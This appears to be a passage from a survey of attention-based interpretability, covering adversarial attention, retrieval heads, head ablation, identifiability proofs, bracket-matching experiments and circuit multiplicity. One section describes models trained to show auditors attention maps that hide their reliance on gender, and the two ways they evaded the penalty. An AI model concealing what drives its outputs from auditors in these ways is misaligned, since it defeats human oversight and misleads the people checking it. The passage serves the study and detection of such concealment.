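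Their other objection is that an explanation can be true without being the only one. Suppose a review says both "a waste of time" and "badly acted", and either phrase is enough for the network to call it negative. An attention map that highlights the first phrase identifies a real reason for the prediction. A map that highlights the second would identify another reason without making the first one false. It would refute only the stronger claim that the network would not have called the review negative without "a waste of time".

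Jain and Wallace had allowed for this possibility, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their requirement makes sense for anyone who wants the whole link between input and output. The two sides therefore disagree less about the networks than about what people claim when they present an attention map. The defence works best when the alternative explanation is also a sensible reason for the output. The word "was" is hardly a reason to think a film is bad, so its vector had probably picked up information from other words. If so, highlighting "was" is misleading whether or not other explanations exist.

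Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the same network with uniform attention, which gives every word the same attention weight. If the network does just as well, there is little point in interpreting the learned attention. Uniform attention lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics and from 0.942 to 0.934 for baseball and hockey. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped the last two tasks. The small differences also weaken any conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from those tasks.

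The next test measures how much attention varies by chance, by training eight copies of each network from different random starting values and comparing their attention maps. The maps were quite stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so finding a very different map for those patients is not surprising.

Then they trained a complete network, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. Its loss is

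$$\mathcal{L} = \text{distance}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat y$ stands for the predictions and $\alpha$ for the attention weights of the adversary $a$ and the original $b$, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards more different attention. Unlike the earlier search, this has to produce one set of parameters that works for every text. It succeeded on all four remaining tasks. On long film reviews, for example, an adversary with clearly different attention had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The maps were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, but a network with different attention and equally good predictions does exist.

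The last test checks whether attention weights are useful outside the network that computed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that processes each word separately, then averages the words using attention weights from outside the model. The table shows its F1 score.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
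| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original network's attention than with attention it learned itself. Ordinary training had therefore directed attention towards words that are informative about the task. The simple model did much worse with the adversary's attention on three of the four tasks, although the adversary was about as accurate as the original network on both sets of film reviews. The adversary must have obtained its information in a way that its attention map does not reveal. This test can show that a map picks out useful words, but not that the network relied on them for a given prediction.

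### Models trained to hide what they use

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that it is easy to train a model to produce misleading attention maps. A company whose hiring software uses applicants' gender could then show an auditor maps with almost no weight on words like "she".

They listed the words that the model should appear to ignore and added a penalty to its loss:

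$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

where $A$ is the total attention on the listed words. With $\lambda = 1$, giving them half of the attention costs 0.69, while giving them 1% costs only 0.01. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a strong clue. The table shows results for BERT with $\lambda = 0.1$, with attention averaged over heads.

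| Task and listed words | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy, attention | With the penalty: accuracy, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician: gender words | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject: gender words | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, below 0.001% |
| Film review plus an irrelevant sentence: the whole review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, below 0.01% |

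In the last row, BERT classified the reviews as accurately as before, even though it put almost no attention on them. But on the same task, a strong penalty reduced the accuracy of a simple network with no mixing between words from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which models got round the penalty. Recurrent networks moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the remaining attention on gender words to zero, a recurrent network still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. The simple network could not move information between words. It made the vectors for gender words much longer, which made up for their small attention weights, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when those weights were set to zero.

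An auditor can catch the second trick by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. That won't reveal the first trick, and neither will Serrano and Smith's method of removing attention from the suspicious words. To catch the first trick, the auditor has to change the text itself, for example by swapping "she" for "he", and see whether the prediction changes.

The penalised network's attention maps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies with the words highlighted according to attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown ordinary attention, but none when shown the penalised network's attention, though that network also relied on gender. They rated the penalised network's maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary maps.

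Low attention to a word is therefore poor evidence that the word doesn't affect the model's output, especially if the people who trained the model had a reason to make it look that way. None of this shows that ordinary training hides a word's influence.

### Moving attention in a language model

A language model has hundreds of heads in many layers, so there is no single attention map to replace, but one can change all the heads at once. Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* to test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain earlier text. They added a constant to the attention scores of those tokens in every head of four small models, checked that attention had shifted, and then tested whether the models improved.

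Attention to the chosen tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (a 16% increase) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (24%), so only a small part of the total attention moved. Dangal and Shakya found no significant benefit in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and some harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B, which they tested with only two random seeds. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it.

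The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The paper reports its results in points of "degradation", defined as the fall in average attention with distance, so it is unclear how far the figures reflect the models' predictions. The check that attention had moved also covered only tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

A separate experiment measured behaviour, using texts that each stated four facts about invented names. The model had to rank the right name above the other three, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. The models that succeeded more often had also lost less attention at that distance, with falls of 82% in OPT-1.3B, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 92% in GPT-2, although Dangal and Shakya say the results are the opposite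 of what the fall in attention would predict. Three models are too few to establish a link between attention and success, but these results are not evidence against one.

The better evidence for their view comes from within a single model, OPT-1.3B, whose success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its attention fell. Even here, moving the fact further back also changed the spacing between it and the other facts. The method is a good way to test whether attention causes a behaviour, provided the last step measures predictions.

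### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging the attention maps of all the heads, a common shortcut for measuring which words mattered to a language model, works for some models and fails badly for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. When asked for the length of a football player's shortest field goal, the model answered 21 yards and listed all three of his distances. Averaging gives equal weight to a head in layer 19 that attended to the numbers "27", "21" and "25" in the match report and to two other heads that attended to seemingly unrelated words.

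Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head that says how much its attention should count. The score of a passage $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives the passage while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient. Suppose there are only two heads. Head A gives two sentences 0.1 and 0.5, and head B gives them 0.6 and 0.1. The plain average favours the first sentence, by 0.35 to 0.30. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 1 for head A and 0 for head B, it favours the second, by 0.5 to 0.1.

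AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations of the text:

1. Take a prompt and the model's answer, and hide a random half or so of the prompt's tokens from every head.
2. Record how probable the original answer still is.
3. Repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 prompts, and adjust the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens predicts those probabilities as well as possible.

That takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. The usual alternative needs at least 32 runs per answer to do about as well, so AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 answers.

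Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether removing the five highest-scoring passages makes the original answer much less likely, and whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients on Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned for the task at hand. Using the scores to remove less important passages improved answers to questions that require two documents. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, using each head's attention to predict the effect of hiding part of an image from the model.

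So attention does contain reliable information about which parts of a prompt matter, once experiments have shown which heads to consult. But AT2 adds its scores together, so it can't properly represent two sentences that state the same fact, where removing either one doesn't change the answer but removing both does. A large coefficient also doesn't prove that the model uses that head, since a head may attend to the right passage without contributing to the answer.

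### Retrieval heads

Attention maps and ablation agree best for heads that copy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle could answer. While the model answered, they counted how often each head attended most strongly to the needle token that the model was writing. A head that did this for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scored 0.9.

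They ran about 600 such tests on each model. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. A model and its fine-tuned versions had largely the same retrieval heads, and the correlations between their head scores were above 0.8.

Removing the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while removing 50 random heads lowered scores far less. The models still wrote fluent sentences, but the sentences were false. One needle was the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The model's answer included the sandwich but not the park when only some of the retrieval heads were removed, and it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge when all of them were removed.

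In Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing retrieval heads harmed step-by-step reasoning, which refers back to the question, and answers about a supplied document. It made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Removing the retrieval heads destroyed recall in OLMo. In Qwen2.5 it lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.58, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 1.00.

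Retrieval heads pass these tests partly because the score used to identify them uses more than attention. It also requires the attended token to match the token the model is writing, which is close to checking that the head copies. Attention alone is less reliable when the answer doesn't repeat the text. For such questions, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranked heads by how much their output raised the logit of the right answer. On most of the models, this ranking found more important heads than one based on attention.

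Removing heads chosen for raising the right answer's logit is bound to lower that logit, so this approach may look circular. The study therefore also removed the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which also strongly affect that logit. Removing these left the answers about as good as before, whereas removing the top 50 heads ruined them in most models.

*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) describes a way to separate attending from writing in models that process images. It takes the 100 heads that attend most to the relevant image and the 100 that write the most information about it, and sorts them into those on both lists, those on only the first and those on only the second. Removing each group in turn shows whether attending or writing is enough by itself. Between 35 and 47 heads were on both lists, so more than half of the heads that attended most to the image were not among those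 that wrote most about it.

### Heads that attend strongly and can be removed

In an early test in 2019, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little, according to Kadem and Zheng. The heads with the largest attention weights were not necessarily the most important, and some could be removed with almost no effect. The same year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch and trained a model to rely on as few heads as possible. They could remove most of the heads without a severe loss in performance.

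A head that attends strongly may have little effect on the output because it attends to a sink or copies only a short vector. It may also do useful work that another head duplicates. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, which needs at least 2 from them to win. If either head is removed, the other still adds 3 and the answer wins, but if both are removed, it loses. Testing heads one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* reports a similar problem. Altering a single retrieval head had no effect because the model already gave its answer a very high probability, so the study altered the 30 strongest together.

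Ablation results also depend on where in the layer the code zeroes a head's coordinates. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the easy mistake of zeroing them after the layer applies its output matrix instead of before. Before that step, each head has its own block of coordinates, so zeroing a block removes that head. The output matrix mixes the blocks, so zeroing the same coordinates afterwards removes part of every head's output. On a copying task, the effects measured in the wrong place had almost no correlation (0.057) with those measured in the right one, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

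With the correct method, the study chose five heads on one set of examples and tested them on another. Removing them did more harm than removing random heads or other heads from the same layers. But the harm was not reliably confined to the copying task, so the result is stronger evidence that these heads matter than that they are for copying.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses stricter criteria and ignores attention weights. It requires that removing a head harm the task being studied more than it harms three comparable tasks. It also tests whether the head's output is enough to produce the answer, by saving that output while the model processes the real question and inserting it while the model processes a different question about the same text. If the head retrieves the answer, that answer should become more likely even though it doesn't answer the second question.

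### Matching the test to the claim

Attention has passed these tests mainly where the vector at a position still stands for the word there, where a few words decide the answer, or where the head copies a word directly to the output. In the later layers of a language model the first condition often fails. The right test depends on what someone wants to conclude from the map:

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
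|---|---|---|
| The map for this task is worth reading | Retrain with uniform attention | The model does equally well |
| The model used this word | Delete or replace the word in the text | The output hardly changes, even with similar words also removed |
| The model ignored this word | The same | The output changes |
| The map ranks words by importance | Remove words in that order, and in random and gradient order | Another order changes the output sooner |
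| Only this word explains the output | Remove the other candidates and keep this one, then the reverse | The output survives without the word |
| This head matters | Remove it, alone and with similar heads, and compare with random heads | Random heads do as much harm |
| This head does a particular job | Also measure tasks that don't need the job | Those tasks suffer as much |
| Attending here causes the behaviour | Move the attention, check that it moved, measure the predictions | The predictions stay the same |

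An attention map can predict which layers matter for one kind of input but not for another, even in the same model. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a system that detects fake speech by attending to 13 layers of a speech model. The attention map hardly changed when Won recalculated it on different samples of the data, which made it look trustworthy. Won then removed the layers one at a time. For recordings of a real voice played back through a loudspeaker, removing layers with more attention tended to do more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.62. For computer-generated speech the correlation was −0.28, which with only 13 layers is indistinguishable from no relationship.

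## Why one attention head or one weight matrix is not enough

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that would leave a prediction unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such weights almost always exist when a text is long, because a head's output then contains fewer numbers than there are attention weights.

### More attention weights than the output can fix

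Take a head that attends to five positions and has value vectors with three entries. Its output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so the five attention weights have to satisfy three equations, one for each entry. They also have to add up to 1, which makes a fourth equation. Five unknowns and four equations leave one number free. Suppose the value vectors are

$$v_1=(1,0,0),\quad v_2=(0,1,0),\quad v_3=(0,0,1),\quad v_4=(1,0,1),\quad v_5=(0,1,1)$$

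Attention weights of (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) can both give the output (0.5, 0.4, 0.5). A reader would conclude from the first set that positions 1 and 5 matter most, and from the second that positions 2 and 4 do.

If a head has $d$ value dimensions and attends over $n$ positions, the weights in each row of its attention map can vary in at least $n-d-1$ independent ways without changing the head's output. A head in BERT has 64 value dimensions, so for a passage of 512 tokens, each row can vary in at least 447 independent ways with the same output.

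The objection that different attention weights can produce the same output applies less to sharply focused heads, such as those that copy a single word, than to heads that spread attention over many words. Attention weights can't be negative, so if a head puts all its attention on one position, any change must move attention from that position to others. The output then stays the same only if some weighted average of the other value vectors happens to equal the vector the head was copying.

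Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of each row that has no effect on the head's output, and called the remainder effective attention. They computed it for BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. It matched ordinary attention on passages shorter than 64 tokens, but the correlation fell as the passages got longer. BERT's middle layers seem to attend heavily to the separator after each passage, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that heads copy only short vectors from the separator also suggests that it contributes little to the output. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they aren't shares of a head's attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a correction that keeps them as proportions.

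Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof leaves out how a head computes its attention weights from queries and keys. If each query and key has 64 entries, the table of scores has a rank of at most 64, however long the text is. Some of the alternative maps may need a table of higher rank, which queries and keys of that size could not produce.

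Bhardwaj and colleagues found that shorter keys rule out more alternative attention weights, which narrows the result, but the weights can still fail to be unique. They also tested transformers with shorter keys or longer value vectors, which make the attention weights easier to determine from the output. These transformers did about as well as standard ones on ten text classification datasets.

A trained head computes exactly one attention map for each text, but the proof shows that two quite different maps can have the same effect on the rest of the model. A striking detail of a map may therefore make no difference to the output.

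### What a network needs to match brackets

Brunner and colleagues showed that alternative maps are possible, but not that training would produce them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task simple enough to answer both questions. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one part of a model in isolation.

The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. For example, "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. A program can check such a text with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. The next closing bracket must always match the one on top.

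One might therefore expect a transformer to attend mainly to the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such stack-like attention maps in 2020, and Yao and colleagues showed in 2021 how to build a transformer that attends this way.

Wen and colleagues worked out what a network actually needs. They assumed two layers, with a first layer that passes on only the type and depth of each bracket (the depth is the number of brackets open at that point). Their argument resembles the pumping lemma, a standard proof technique for formal languages, in which one repeats part of a text as often as one likes:

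1. Take a text that ends in a closing bracket but still has an open one, and insert a matched pair such as "()" into it many times. The correct continuation stays the same, because matched pairs have no effect on what is still open.
2. Each inserted pair adds the same vector to the total that the second-layer head collects. The network then rescales this total to a fixed length.
3. If that vector is not zero, enough copies of it will swamp everything else. The network can then no longer tell which type of bracket is still open, so it makes mistakes.

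A network that works on texts of any length must therefore make the two brackets of a pair cancel:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

Here $s$ is the score that the last position gives each bracket, and $v$ is the bracket's value vector with its mean subtracted. Because the value vectors don't depend on which position is attending, the difference between the two scores must be the same whichever closing bracket comes last. Wen and colleagues call this requirement the balance condition. They proved that it is necessary under mild assumptions, and that a network can meet it and solve the task perfectly.

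The balance condition doesn't require the head to attend to the last unmatched bracket, or to any other particular place. Even uniform attention satisfies it, because all the scores are equal and their difference is always zero. The head only needs opposite value vectors for the two brackets of a pair. Suppose an outer square bracket has the vector $a$, and the round brackets inside it have the vectors $b$ and $-b$. For "[()()", the vectors add up to

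$$a + b - b + b - b = a$$

The later part of the network can use $a$ to detect that a square bracket is still open. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform and got more than 99% accuracy. The value vectors in these networks carry all the information about brackets, so it can't be read from the attention maps.

Real networks process only texts of limited length and never reach a perfect score. Wen and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version, in which a matched pair may leave a small remainder. The longer the texts a network handles well, the smaller this remainder must be relative to the rest of the total.

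### One matrix in two different networks

Wen and colleagues also proved that a single weight matrix may reveal nothing about what a network computes. They constructed networks that share one matrix but compute different functions. Rescaling neurons or changing the basis inside a head, by contrast, alters the weights without changing the function.

The proof starts from a large transformer with random weights. If it is wide enough and has four times as many layers as some smaller transformer, it can very probably be made to imitate the smaller one just by setting some of its weights to zero. Half of the layers imitate the smaller transformer, and the other half just pass their input along. One can choose which layers do which.

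One can prune a large network in two ways, to imitate two transformers that do completely different things, and keep one weight matrix identical in both by putting it in a layer that only passes information along. Someone who examined only this matrix could not tell which of the two pruned networks it came from.

The theorem proves that such pairs of networks exist, but ordinary training wouldn't produce them, and the proof doesn't show how often a trained matrix is this uninformative. Some single matrices can be used to answer narrow questions. An embedding matrix can reveal which tokens rarely appeared in training, because each of its rows belongs to a known token, but a matrix in the middle of a network has no such labels.

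### Forty networks with different maps

The proofs leave open whether training might favour stack-like maps anyway. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on texts of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested at most four deep. Every network predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on new texts of the same kind. Most of their second-layer maps were not stack-like, and the maps changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and the random starting weights.

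The researchers trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the resulting attention maps on one text, four nested pairs of square brackets followed by four nested pairs of round ones. The variation between two maps is the sum of the squared differences between their attention weights, so identical maps score 0.

| Networks compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Two layers, with position encoding | 2.20 |
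| Two layers, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer constrained to pass on only type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |

The first two figures are close to the figure for random maps, even though all the networks had learned the same task. Each layer has only one head, so the differences can't come from the same heads appearing in a different order. But the constrained networks had similar maps, so training doesn't always produce this variation. Wen and colleagues suspect that fixing the first layer leaves fewer solutions that work for the second. An ordinary first layer can encode the brackets in many ways, and each may need a different map in the layer above.

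The networks did much worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets than on short ones. Among those with a constrained first layer, the networks in which matched pairs cancelled less completely tended to do worst on the long texts, so the balance condition predicted a difference in accuracy that the attention maps did not. When the researchers penalized networks for changing their predictions after extra matched pairs were added to the start of a text, the pairs cancelled better and accuracy on long texts improved. Calculating how well the pairs cancel requires the queries, keys and value vectors together.

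An attention map that looks meaningful can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained other networks to copy their input. In a one-layer network that was more than 90% accurate, the head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying opening ones. The network could copy without the head because the residual stream already carries each token forward.

These results apply to interpreting parts of a model in isolation. Wen and colleagues say the results don't contradict research that works out a whole circuit in a particular model, such as the work on induction heads. The bracket experiments also used tiny networks. In large models with many heads, researchers find heads with clear patterns, and the theorems don't rule this out.

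### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Studying whole circuits has a similar problem, because more than one circuit may explain the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every sub-network and found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own.

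They also looked for ways to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 descriptions that fitted its activations. One description might be "at least one input is on, but not both", and another "the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse". Both give the right answers, but they describe different intermediate steps.

A stricter test changes values inside the network and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way, yet 159 ways of mapping them onto the network passed perfectly.

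The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median rose from 38 circuit descriptions with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing only the simplest circuits still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

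Language models are far larger and learn far more tasks, so these counts don't carry over to them directly. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in three published models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, using questions that take two steps to answer. One asked for the villain in the story whose hero is the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those recorded when the model was given only the first step, "Who is the main character?" This usually made the intermediate answer, "Simba", more likely than the final answer, "Scar".

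Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the Lion King answer. For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
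| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs testing on new questions. The pattern makes sense, though, because a small influence from almost any part of the model can change an uncertain answer.

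### Whether different circuits are different explanations

Two circuits with different parts may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, which might suggest that the models handle the two kinds of token differently.

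Makou and colleagues found that the connections identified with one group of tokens also helped on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of tokens gave different circuits. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable versions of a circuit. They also ran the search on small transformers that used two separate mechanisms, and it detected the difference.

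In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found that varying the method of analysis changed the circuit identified for a single task. The task was to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. When Mahale compared what the circuits do, their agreement was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

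The 4% figure exaggerates the disagreement, because about a third of the circuits had 10 connections and another third had 5,000 or 10,000. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can have at most 0.1% of their combined connections in common. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38% of pairs, so the search finds something real, but its results depend heavily on the settings.

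The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues used one method on different inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method and used a different model and task. Even when one method produces interchangeable circuits, another method may not find an equivalent one.

How much it matters to have a unique explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need one. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence usually picks out a class of explanations that fit it equally well. Someone who wants to know how the model works has to narrow that class down. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when a network contains several routes that are each sufficient. If either of two routes can produce the answer, an explanation that describes only the smaller one would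 be incomplete.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models work the same way without first describing how they work. The method alters parts of each model outside its circuit, then checks whether internal vectors from the two models remain about as similar as vectors from altered copies of one model. On the John and Mary task, similarity scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Somebody must find the circuits before the method can be used, so any mistakes in them carry over into the comparison.

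### Retraining with new seeds

A practical way to test an interpretation is to retrain the model with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 model designs, training 50 copies of each smaller design and 5 copies of each 12-layer design. They matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention maps over 100 prompts.

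In a network with eight layers, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least consistent, and longer prompts made the differences larger. These scores may overstate how similar the heads are, because two heads that attend mainly to the first token will have similar maps even if they otherwise behave differently. Training with AdamW instead of Adam made the heads of deeper networks more consistent with almost no change in perplexity.

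The residual stream was more consistent between copies than the heads were. Bali and colleagues measured the stream with a different score, one that ignores rotations, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those for the heads. The result does fit the bracket experiments, in which networks with very different maps gave the same answers.

To check a reading in this way:

1. Train several copies on the same data with new seeds. Other teams have already published such copies of BERT and some Pythia models.
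2. Match heads by what they do, not by their numbers.
3. Compare the differences between copies with the differences between random maps, as Wen and colleagues did.
4. In each copy, examine the head together with the parts that feed it and the parts that read its output. Multiply their matrices, then ablate them separately and together.
5. Repeat any automated search for a circuit. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on inputs that played no part in finding it.

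A pattern that recurs across seeds supports a claim about what this kind of training tends to produce. A pattern that doesn't recur may still correctly describe the one model where it was found, just as one of the bracket networks might use a stack even if the others don't. An auditor judging a single released model usually can't retrain it and needs to know only what that model does, so examining connected parts and intervening on them matters more than comparing seeds.
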